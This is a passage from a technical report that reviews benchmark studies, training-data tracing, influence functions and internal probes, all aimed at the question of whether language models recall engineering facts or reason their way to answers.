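Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, supplied short lists of facts instead of documents, and took the facts from another model:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, answers a science question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 extracts the general facts from that reasoning as separate sentences, such as "One gallon is equivalent to 16 cups."
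3. A smaller model answers the same question with these facts at the start of the prompt.

As a control, the researchers also gave each small model facts from its own reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The reasoning-trained versions are the same small models after extra training on worked solutions in mathematics and science.

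| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Original model, facts from its own reasoning | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| Original model, facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning-trained version | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Reasoning-trained version, facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5% | 54.7% |

Facts from DeepSeek-R1 helped both models more than the reasoning training did, and the researchers conclude that recalling the relevant knowledge is a critical bottleneck. When both versions of a model had the same facts, the reasoning-trained version still scored 7 to 11 points higher. Even with the facts, the reasoning-trained versions got nearly half of the questions wrong.

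A further experiment tested whether the small models lacked the facts or failed to recall them. The researchers trained a version of Qwen on mathematics alone and extracted facts from its reasoning about questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. When asked about those facts directly, the original model got 82.5 percent right and the mathematics-trained version 81.5 percent, so the training had added little or no knowledge. Yet giving the original model these facts raised its score on the test questions from 59.0 to 63.7 percent. It could recall most of the facts when asked directly but had failed to do so when the test questions required them. Calderon and colleagues found something similar with facts from Wikipedia.

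This makes recall harder to separate from reasoning, because working out which facts a problem needs is arguably part of reasoning. An engineer may know the second sentence of section 25.303 and still not notice that it applies to the load in question. Someone who then quotes the sentence supplies the fact and also shows that it is relevant. The gain from supplied facts therefore overstates how much of the difficulty came from recall alone.

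These were small models from 2024, and the questions came from general science tests. In *EngTrace*, supplying the equations clearly helped only the weakest of three newer models, which suggests that recall may be less of a bottleneck on textbook engineering problems.

### Four versions of the same question

Engineers usually have to find the facts they need in documents rather than being given a list. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models do when they have to take this extra step. Its benchmark, DeR², has research-level questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025, some of them in engineering. Doctoral students wrote the questions and listed the concepts needed to answer each one. They also collected documents that contain those concepts, along with distractors, which are documents on the same topic that don't help.

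Each model answers every question under four conditions: with no added material, with the correct concepts, with the relevant documents, and with the relevant documents plus the distractors. The table shows the scores of some of the 14 models.

| Model | Question only | Correct concepts | Relevant documents | Relevant documents plus distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
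| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

Subtracting one condition from another gives a measure of each kind of failure. For Gemini 3 Pro:

knowledge loss = 80.9 − 64.2 = 16.7

retrieval loss = 80.9 − 68.3 = 12.6

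noise loss = 68.3 − 53.7 = 14.6

reasoning loss = 100 − 80.9 = 19.1

Knowledge loss is the number of points lost when the model doesn't have the concepts. Retrieval loss is the number lost because the model has to extract them from documents, and noise loss is the number lost to distractors. Ying and colleagues refer to reasoning loss but don't give a formula. This report calculates it as the points still missing when the model has every concept on the list.

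The paper uses "retrieval loss" in two ways, so figures with that label may not be comparable. In its table of results, the term means the whole drop in score from the correct concepts to the full set of documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 80.9 − 53.7 = 27.2, the sum of the 12.6 and 14.6 above.

The losses differ a good deal between models. GPT-5.2 lost 12.4 points when it had to extract the concepts but only 0.3 to distractors. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 20.4 points to extraction and 12.0 to distractors.

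Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. Ying and colleagues suggest that these models abandoned a workable line of reasoning from memory and failed to build a new one from the documents. The test procedure may also have contributed, because it cut the middle out of texts longer than 30,000 characters. In one published failure, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning includes a note that a derivation was missing from the truncated paper. The model then used the formula for a simpler case from a later section, and its answer left out a term.

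### Screening out remembered answers

Giving a model the documents reveals little if it already remembers the answer, so Ying and colleagues screened every question. Annotators asked an offline model, such as DeepSeek-R1, each question three times without the concepts and three times with them. A question passed only if all three answers were wrong without the concepts and at least one was right and at least one wrong with them. The annotators also checked that none of the supplied documents contained the answer.

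Even so, the tested models scored between 49.3 and 65.8 when given only the question. Some of this may be partial credit, since the marking scheme has steps of a quarter of a point. Most of the tested models are also newer than DeepSeek-R1, and some may have trained on the papers behind the questions or be better at working out the answers. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations, so the screening doesn't guarantee that a correct answer came from the documents.

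The screening also affects the size of the losses. It kept only questions that the screening model couldn't answer without the concepts and sometimes got wrong with them, so the set will tend to show both a knowledge loss and a reasoning loss. The losses are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often missing knowledge causes errors on ordinary engineering questions.

### Concepts that a model can name but not apply

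DeepSeek-V3.1 failed one question in a way that more knowledge might not fix. It had to work out how many equations a certain algebraic method produces for three permutations (reorderings) of the numbers 1 to 4. The prompt included the concepts behind the method, but the model had to build the system of equations and count them.

The model named the method correctly but made up a rule for the count. It counted the places where each permutation steps down to a smaller number. The permutation 2143 steps down twice, from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 3, and the other two step down once each, so its total was 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The correct answer is 7.

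An engineering equivalent would be a model that correctly describes how a standard combines loads and then simply adds them together.

It is hard to say how common such failures are. Ying and colleagues had a judge model label the errors of five models, and they conclude that when the concepts are supplied, most of the remaining errors are procedural. Their counts don't support this very well. With the concepts in the prompt, the models averaged about 13 labels each for missing or misused concepts and 8 for faulty reasoning. The labels also total only about 22 per model, although the paper describes a sample of 50 wrong answers with at least one label each.

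The judge also checked each model's reasoning against a list of the concepts it needed. The models used about 69 percent of those concepts when given the list in the prompt and 28 percent when given the relevant documents, the same as with no documents. The documents still raised these models' average score by 6.5 points, so the judge may have missed concepts that the models expressed in other words.

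### A rulebook for racing cars

DeR² tests theoretical research, which is some way from checking a design against a standard. Doris, Grandi and colleagues (2024), in *DesignQA*, came closer by using the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design, build and race cars. The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provided computer models of its car and test data. The 1,451 questions cover three kinds of work:

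- **Finding rules.** The model quotes a numbered rule or lists every rule about a topic, such as suspension.
- **Recognising components.** It names a highlighted part or decides whether a part is visible.
- **Judging compliance.** It decides from a drawing or from test data whether the design meets a rule.

A typical rule sets a minimum wheelbase of 1,525 mm. *MCERF* (2026), a later study that applies more advanced document search to the same benchmark, includes this rule as a sample item.

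Doris and colleagues tested five models released in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o did best overall. It received either the whole rulebook or passages chosen by a simple document search.

| Task | Random baseline | GPT-4o, whole rulebook | GPT-4o, document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule | 0.082 | 0.885 | 0.186 |
| List the rules on a topic | 0.137 | 0.424 | 0.376 |
| Name a component | 0.358 | 0.540 | 0.525 (no rulebook text) |
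| Decide whether a component is visible | 0.500 | 0.726 | 0.710 |
| Check dimensions | 0.500 | 0.825 | 0.675 |
| Check performance | 0.500 | 0.938 | 0.750 |

The first three rows show overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others show the share of correct answers. The last row is based on only 16 questions, so each one accounts for about 6 percentage points.

The document made the largest difference when the model had to quote rules. When the search missed the right passage, GPT-4o often replied that the rule wasn't in the text it had received. The rulebook is public, but the model evidently wasn't reciting it from memory, at least under these instructions.

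The rulebook made almost no difference in naming components. GPT-4o had the terms but couldn't match them to the pictures. When shown the steering wheel, steering column and steering rack in separate images, it answered "impact attenuator" twice and "front hoop" once.

The same task provides weak evidence of recall, since it covered only 31 components. GPT-4o did better on components the rulebook formally defines (0.78) than on those it mentions repeatedly without defining (0.47). The gap also appeared when the model had no rulebook text (0.69 and 0.47), so reading the definitions can't explain it. Doris and colleagues suggest the models had seen labelled pictures of these parts in training.

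Most of the errors in checking dimensions came from reading the drawings. Of the 11 errors that the researchers describe for GPT-4o, five came from measuring with a scale bar, two from confusing one component with another, and one from misreading 0.9 as 9. Two more were failures of reasoning, in which the model used a single dimension when it should have added or subtracted two. In the remaining case, the model consulted the wrong rule.

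To test whether errors came from poor search or poor use of the text, the researchers also gave one model, LLaVA-1.5, passages certain to contain relevant text. Its score for quoting rules rose from 0.112 to 0.699, but its accuracy in checking dimensions rose only from 0.408 to 0.482, about the level of guessing. Finding the rules was this small model's main obstacle to quoting them, but not to applying them.

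All of these models are more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do with a rulebook. The benchmark also lacks a true closed-book condition for most tasks, so it can't show how many compliance questions a model could answer from memory or from the drawing alone.

### Answers checked against standards

*IndustryBench* (2026) tests models closed-book and gives the source text only to the judge model that scores their answers. Its 2,049 questions are about buying industrial products, and they are written in Chinese and based on Chinese national standards and product records. The judge first scores each answer from 0 to 3 against a reference answer. In a separate check, it uses the source text to look for contradictions of safety-critical requirements, such as an operating limit or a required material. Any such contradiction reduces the score to 0.

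| Model | Score before penalty | Score after penalty | Answers with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.253 | 2.083 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.131 | 2.071 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.164 | 2.011 | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.174 | 1.929 | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.664 | 1.394 | 20.7% |

The penalty raised GPT-5.4 from sixth to third among the 17 models and lowered Kimi K2.5 from third to tenth. A domain expert who reviewed 200 answers from another model confirmed 24 of the judge's 27 flags and found no violations that the judge had missed. But nearly four fifths of the questions come from product records, and a closed-book model may be unable to know a particular product's limits. Some of the violations may therefore be reasonable general advice that doesn't fit the product in the record.

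All 17 models scored lowest on standards and terminology, averaging 1.462, compared with 2.206 on the principles of industrial processes. This fits poorly with a simple recall hypothesis, which predicts good results where there are many public documents. The researchers kept only questions whose core claims they could confirm by a web search, so the facts were available. As with the specific values in *IndustrialKnowEval*, models seem to learn how an industry works better than what its standards require.

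Extended thinking lowered the final scores of 12 of the 13 models tested with and without it. Their average score before the penalty was almost the same either way, at about 2.09, so thinking evidently did little to fill gaps in the models' knowledge. But the average penalty more than doubled with thinking, from 0.150 to 0.323. The researchers suggest that thinking led to longer answers with more unsupported details, any of which could contradict the source.

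An open-book run would make these results much more informative. If the standards scores rose sharply when the models had the source text, the main problem would be missing or unrecalled knowledge. If they didn't, the models would be having trouble with the language or logic of the standards.

### Leaks, long documents and ignored text

Supplied text can reveal the method as well as the facts. In one DeR² question, the model must determine how the running time of a learning algorithm grows. The supplied concepts describe the algorithm almost step by step, ending with the exhaustive search that takes up most of the time. A model given these concepts no longer needs to figure out how such an algorithm could work. *EngiBench*'s knowledge-enhanced problems have a milder version of this flaw because they list the formulas to use.

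Li and colleagues checked the facts from 300 pieces of reasoning for leaks and report that none gave away an answer. But in one of their own examples, the model must identify which of four structures plays no part in a gene therapy, and the facts from DeepSeek-R1 include statements that two of the four are not involved in the relevant process. A model could use those statements to narrow the options to two.

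They also mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions on the same subject. Qwen's gain on MMLU-Pro fell from 9.8 to 5.9 points and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. The researchers take the remaining gain as a sign that the facts are general knowledge and not hints. But the original facts were still in the prompt, so any hints in them were too. A safer test would supply the published rule, chosen by someone who hasn't seen a worked solution.

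Long documents cause a different problem, because the test then measures reading as well as engineering. The Formula SAE rulebook is about 70,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Models given the whole rulebook sometimes quoted a neighbouring rule, or one with a similar number, such as F.3.2.1 instead of V.3.2.1. Such an error doesn't show whether the model can apply the correct rule. An evaluator can measure the effect of length by supplying the relevant clause alone and then the full document.

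A model may also ignore the document and answer from memory. Suppose a car has a wheelbase of 1,530 mm and the evaluator supplies the real rule, which sets a minimum of 1,525 mm. The model can correctly answer that the car complies without using the text. If the evaluator labels the rulebook as hypothetical and changes the minimum to 1,540 mm, the car no longer complies, and a model that relies on the remembered limit will get the answer wrong.

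Finally, if a model answers better with the document, the improvement doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or had learned it in training but failed to recall it. This distinction matters for the recall hypothesis because only the second case means that the document left a trace in the model. The evaluator can check by asking for the fact directly, without the document, although a wrong answer wouldn't prove that the fact was missing.

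## Evidence from training data and from inside the model

Benchmark scores can't show directly whether an answer came from a training document. Some researchers have therefore tried to trace answers to particular training texts, while others have measured what happens inside a model as it processes a question.

### Free documents and documents for sale

US federal regulations are free to read online, and US law gives the federal government no copyright in its own works. These regulations include the mine-safety rules in Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations and the aircraft rules in Title 14. NASA also publishes many of its standards and technical reports for free. A developer who collects text from the web would probably get much of this material, often in several copies.

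Many other standards come from private bodies that sell them. These bodies include ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), ASTM International (materials and testing), and SAE International (vehicles and aircraft). An ordinary web crawl would find mainly the titles and summaries of these standards, and quotations from them in other texts.

Some private standards become part of the law. Legislators usually name the standard without reproducing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A model could therefore be able to reproduce a building code word for word but only cite the steel standard it requires by number.

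US courts have made some of these standards easier to find. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, posted hundreds of incorporated standards online, and ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2023). In 2023, a federal appeals court held that the posting was fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The Mass Law Blog, which criticised the decision, notes that it rested on the facts of that case.

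In April 2026, a second appeals court applied similar reasoning to a for-profit company. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes' Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely Fair Use* (2026) reports that UpCodes had posted ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium used in construction. In a preliminary ruling, the court declined to order UpCodes to remove the standards, but found that it knew too little about the harm to ASTM's sales, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). Recent cases have generally, though not uniformly, gone against the standards bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and a bill called the Pro Codes Act would address the issue.

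Neither case was about training AI. The law firm Reed Smith writes in *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* that the UpCodes decision is "not a green light for AI training". Robertson (2026) reports in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* that the decision may help AI companies in court but could be hard to apply to them.

Readers need an account to see the ten ASTM standards in the UpCodes case, so a crawler may not have reached them. ASTM has updated nine of the ten, but UpCodes still displays the versions that a 2018 building code incorporates. A model that learned from free copies may therefore recall superseded requirements. An evaluator could test this by asking about a value that changed between editions. Consistently giving the older value would suggest recall, although the model might have learned it from a textbook.

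| Kind of document | What a web crawl could collect |
|---|---|
| US federal regulations on aircraft and mine safety | The full text, often in several copies |
| NASA standards and technical reports | The full text of the public ones |
| ISO, ASTM and SAE standards | Mostly titles, summaries and quotations |
| Private standards incorporated into US law | Sometimes the full text, often of an older edition |
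| One mine's operating procedures | Usually nothing |

*Pre-Flight*'s conjecture that open documentation explains good aviation scores would need a search of the training data to support it.

### Searching the training text for an answer

The developers of the highest-scoring models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a given standard. A few developers do publish all of theirs, including the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the full training data of its OLMo models. If a standard is in that collection, other developers could probably have found it too, but that doesn't prove they used it.

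The simplest way to look for copying is to compare the word sequences in an answer with those in a document that the model may have memorised, which needs no training data. *IndustrialKnowEval* did this with its source passages and found that only 0.09 percent of the word sequences in the responses matched. But this comparison can detect copying only from the document that the evaluator chose.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the whole of OLMo's training data, which for the largest model comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

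1. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the stretches with the least common combinations of words. The number it keeps is 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens leaves 23 stretches.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
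5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the question and answer together.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the index holds every passage in alphabetical order, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

An evaluator could use the tool to check whether OLMo has memorised section 25.303, whose grammatical error makes the official wording easy to recognise. Numbers such as "1.5" may be harder to trace, because the tool ends a match at a full stop and might treat a decimal point the same way.

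A match between a model's output and its training data doesn't show that the model copied its answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo correctly solves a combinatorics competition problem. One line of its working, calculating the 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears word for word in the training data. The model may have recalled the line, but a model that worked it out would have written much the same thing. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

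The absence of a match is also weak evidence of reasoning. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupted the match. Changing a load from 100 to 137 kN in a worked example would also interrupt a match.

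Where the matches occur in an answer also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers to moral questions and found little copying overall. Of the copied tokens, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate thinking and only about 1 percent were in its decision. The researchers take this as a sign that the judgement was not copied. But a decision is usually much shorter than the thinking before it, so it would contain few of the copied tokens even if it were copied.

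### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how a model's answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more or less in training. The exact way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two models, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. The standard approximation is

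influence of document d on answer a = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d is the gradient for the document, which describes how the model's error on the document changes with each parameter, and gₐ is the gradient for the answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that makes the document more probable also tends to make the answer more probable. The Hessian, H, corrects for how sharply the training error curves in different directions. For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it as well.

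*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare recall with reasoning in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

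The researchers then ranked 5 million training documents by their estimated influence on each response and searched the top 500 for the answer.

| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

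The documents that most influenced answers to factual questions often contained those answers. For the slope questions, the influential documents often showed how to calculate a slope with different numbers, in mathematics or code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. The researchers saw no such correlation for most factual questions or for most control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

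The sample did contain some answers to the reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues searched part of it and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500. They found a complete answer for only one. The models had therefore seen at least some of the intermediate results, but the documents containing them had little estimated influence.

This is good evidence that a model can depend on different kinds of text for recall and for reasoning. However, it comes from very simple mathematics problems, and the 2.5 billion tokens sampled are only part of the models' training data. Ruis and colleagues concede that rare documents outside the sample could have mattered more, but they consider this unlikely.

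They also left out fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good responses, which can include worked solutions. The line of combinatorics that OLMo reproduced came from such data, so a study of the first stage alone could miss the source of some reasoning steps.

For the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. This is the opposite of what one might expect if facts depended on a few specific documents. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also acknowledge that the difference could be noise.

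### Operating procedures contain both the method and the answer

The contrast between facts and methods is harder to apply to engineering. A web page that explains slopes teaches a method without containing the answer to a particular slope question. An operating procedure for isolating a conveyor also teaches a method, but it contains the answer to a question that asks for the steps.

If an influence study ranked this procedure first for a question about isolating a conveyor, the ranking would not show whether the model recited the steps or adapted them to the case in the question. The textbook exercise with a limit load of 100 kN is just as ambiguous, because it demonstrates the method and is also nearly identical to the 120 kN question.

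The question therefore has to require something that isn't in the procedure. An evaluator could describe a conveyor with a second power supply and ask what is missing from the usual steps. If documents about isolating other kinds of machine ranked highly, that would suggest the model was using a general method. If only the conveyor procedure ranked highly, the evaluator would still have to read the answer to see whether the model had adapted the steps.

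### Training again without the supporting text

Ruis and colleagues partly checked their method on a fine-tuned model. Removing the most influential fine-tuning documents lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number of randomly chosen ones. They couldn't repeat the main stage of training, but a November 2026 study did so with much smaller models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact (here, Warsaw and Poland), and often those that mentioned only one. They tested 3,221 facts whose two halves appeared together at least ten times in the full text. The model trained on the full text got 20.5 percent of these right, and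 the other model got 17.3 percent.

The researchers describe this as a small effect, but the average combines a larger loss with a partly offsetting gain. The first model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts, and the second got 261 of those wrong, or about 40 percent. The second model must also have answered correctly on about 160 facts that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, the model was more likely to choose Prague for the Czech Republic.

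The model still gave correct answers for the other 60 percent of the known facts after their supporting sentences were removed. Some of these answers may have been guesses based on related facts, and the filter may have missed some sentences. A model could therefore give the right value from an engineering standard even if its developer had excluded the standard and every sentence they recognised as quoting it.

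Sindlinger and colleagues then tested influence functions on the facts that had disappeared. Removing the sentences had removed these facts, so a good method should rank those sentences highly. On Wikipedia, at most 26 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With a method close to the one Ruis and colleagues used, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France.

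These models were tiny by current standards, and influence functions may work better on larger ones. Still, the result weakens any conclusion that depends on a document not appearing near the top of a ranking. The difference that Ruis and colleagues found earlier between factual and reasoning questions is more robust, because they used the same method for both.

Researchers also disagree about whether influence estimates are better than an ordinary word search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that word search does better on some benchmarks and worse on others. In *DATE-LM* (2025), influence estimates and related methods did better than word search after the researchers altered the data so that a question and its source no longer shared identifying words.

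*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses invented facts, which can only come from the documents that state them. It reports that tracing works less well when several documents repeat a fact. The 1.5 safety factor would therefore be harder to trace than a limit from a single obscure report.

### Invented references as a sign of exposure

When the training data is not public, researchers sometimes infer what a model was trained on from how well it recalls facts it could hardly work out. References to published papers are a good example, because nobody can derive a paper's authors and year from engineering principles.

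In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references on topics in four fields and looked up all 69,557 in three databases. The table shows the share that the databases did not confirm, which Naser counts as invented.

| Field | References not confirmed |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
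| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

Naser's explanation is that models see more AI papers than structural engineering papers in training, because AI researchers post much of their work on open sites while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Two other results fit this explanation. Between 77 and 92 percent of each model's confirmed references were to open-access papers, compared with perhaps 50 to 55 percent of the published literature. Models also made more errors when asked for recent papers (74.1 percent) than for classic ones (55.0 percent), which other texts have had more time to cite. But Naser did not examine any training data, so the explanation is an inference.

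"Invented" is also too strong a word for many of these references. The matching score gives most weight to the title, and a reference needs at least 80 points out of 100 to count as confirmed. Of the unconfirmed references, 58.3 percent scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 references from that range and judged 71 to be real. If all references in the range count as real, the overall share of invented ones falls from 41.7 to 17.4 percent. Naser doesn't give rates by field under this looser standard.

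The gap between fields may have other causes too. One of the three databases covers computer science and biomedicine particularly well, so real papers in structural engineering may have been harder to confirm. The field rates also appear to include references that models picked from a supplied list. That would explain why the overall rate of 41.7 percent is lower than both the rate for recent papers and the rate for classic papers. A better test of recall would leave out the prompts that supplied a list.

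Even with these problems, the audit is some evidence against the idea that engineering is unusually well represented in training data. However, it covers only research papers, and models may have learned building codes better than structural engineering journals. Naser also excluded the largest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus.

The audit suggests an easy way to check a recalled detail such as a clause number, which is to ask several models and see whether they agree. The databases confirmed only 16.5 percent of the titles that just one model had named, but 95.6 percent of those that at least three had named. Agreement would be less reassuring for a technical value, because models can make the same mistake, as they did with the safety cones in *Pre-Flight*.

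### Looking for recall and reasoning inside a model

If recall and reasoning are different processes, they might leave different traces inside a model. Wang and colleagues, whose definitions of the two terms appear at the start, looked for such traces in November 2026. They classed eight of their 24 benchmarks as mainly testing knowledge and the other 16 as mainly testing reasoning. None is an engineering benchmark. Most of the internal measurements come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

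Their first measure is attention entropy. As a model processes text, it gives each earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one. The entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

H is 0 if all the attention goes to one token, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it is spread evenly over four. A low value therefore means that attention is concentrated on a few tokens. The second measure, activation sparsity, is the share of values in a layer's output that are within 0.01 of zero.

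Sparsity in the model's first few layers varied visibly between benchmarks, but it didn't separate knowledge from reasoning. The benchmarks with the lowest sparsity included both SciQ, a set of school science questions that mainly tests recall, and CommonsenseQA, which the researchers class as reasoning.

A control experiment then weakened the pattern itself. The researchers had taken their measurements at the last token of each question, and the benchmarks end their questions in different ways. When they added the same ending, "Answer:", to every question, the differences between benchmarks shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed, with a correlation of only 0.37 between the old and new orders. Adjusting for question length had left the order almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.92. Much of the apparent difference between tasks therefore came from how the questions ended.

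Attention entropy was more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It tended to fluctuate more while the model was writing a wrong answer, both on SciQ and on two reasoning benchmarks, MathQA and LogiQA. These fluctuations could help flag unreliable answers, but they don't show whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out.

### Is the answer there before the model starts writing?

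Wang and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right option from a model's internal state before the model writes anything. If a probe succeeds, the internal state already contains information about the answer. The table compares the best results for Qwen2.5-7B with always guessing the most common option.

| Benchmark | Main demand | Probe accuracy above the baseline |
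|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA (biomedicine) | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA (word problems) | Reasoning | 11 points |

The probes did better on the knowledge benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the difference came from SciQ, and the gap between BioMixQA and LogiQA was only 4 points. Two other small models showed a clearer contrast. The researchers had used different prompts for the two kinds of benchmark, so they ran each benchmark with both prompts and found that the contrast remained.

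On MathQA, Qwen2.5-7B got 38.6 percent right with the standard prompt and 83.3 percent when told to think step by step. On SciQ, it scored about 94 percent either way. These scores suggest that the model could answer most of the science questions immediately but had to write out its working for many of the mathematical ones. If a probe fails to find an answer inside the model, however, the answer may still be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

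Across all the benchmarks, step-by-step prompting raised the reasoning score of 14 of the 16 models, with a median gain of 3.6 points. Knowledge scores rose by a median of 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. This fits the prediction that extended thinking helps most with questions that need several steps.

Some of the individual gains may have little to do with reasoning. With step-by-step prompting, gpt-oss-20b rose from 51.5 to 81.0 percent on SciQ. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B scored 88.5 percent without it, so gpt-oss-20b's low starting score suggests trouble with the answer format more than a lack of knowledge of school science.

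All the internal results are correlations. Wang and colleagues didn't switch off or alter any part of a model to see whether its answers changed, so they make no claim about cause. An engineering version of the study would also need recall and reasoning questions about the same rules.

### Replacing the right option with "none of the above"

In their last test, Wang and colleagues removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and made "none of the above" the right answer. They tested six models on MathQA and SciQ, with and without step-by-step prompting. Accuracy fell significantly in all 24 comparisons, with a median drop of 34.6 points. When they kept the correct option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong option, the median drop was only 1.2 points.

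The question about the margin of safety shows what the test can detect. The correct margin is 0.10, and the wrong options might be 0.65 (which leaves out the safety factor), 0.18 (which uses a factor of 1.4) and 1.475 (which ignores the brackets). A model can choose 0.10 by recognising it as the most plausible value on the list, but if 0.10 is removed, the model has to rely on its own calculation enough to reject every number listed.

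Wang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the right answer being among the options. Step-by-step prompting reduced this dependence for several models on MathQA but didn't remove it. Another explanation is that models avoid choosing "none of the above". That habit would lower their scores sharply when that option is correct and hardly at all when it is wrong, which is the pattern the researchers found.

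The drop shows that a multiple-choice score can overstate what a model would produce unaided, whether the question asks for a remembered fact or a calculation. It occurred on both benchmarks, so it doesn't distinguish recall from reasoning.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by first asking the same question without any options. If the model calculates a margin of 0.10 but then picks 0.18 from the altered list, it can do the calculation, and the answer format caused the error. If it can't reach 0.10 without the options, its original success probably depended on the right number being listed.

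## Design and simulation tasks whose answers are in no document

In a design task, a model has to produce a design that works, and many answers may be acceptable. The evaluator runs each proposed design in a simulator, a program that calculates how the design would behave, and compares the result with the requirements. If nobody has published that combination of requirements, the model has no finished answer to recall.

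Controlling the temperature of a stirred tank is a simple example. Suppose that each kilowatt of heating eventually warms the tank by 2 °C, and that the tank has a time constant of 10 minutes, which is the time it takes to complete about 63 percent of a change. A common choice is a proportional-integral controller, which responds to both the current temperature error and the error accumulated so far. With a standard tuning rule, the time constant of the controlled tank is

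10 / (2 × gain) minutes

The gain is the heating, in kilowatts, that the controller immediately adds for each degree of error. The tank completes 98 percent of a change in about four time constants. If it has to do so within 8 minutes, the time constant can be at most 2 minutes, so the gain must be at least 2.5. If the heater has only 20 kW to spare and the target rises by 5 °C, the gain can be at most 20 / 5 = 4, so any gain from 2.5 to 4 passes.

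A model can still recall much of this answer. The type of controller, the tuning rule and the formula are in textbooks, and the model may also remember a typical starting gain. But a remembered gain of 1 or 6 fails here, so the model has to find a value that meets this task's limits. Harder tasks have more constraints, and a change that satisfies one often violates another.

### EngDesign, from specification to simulated test

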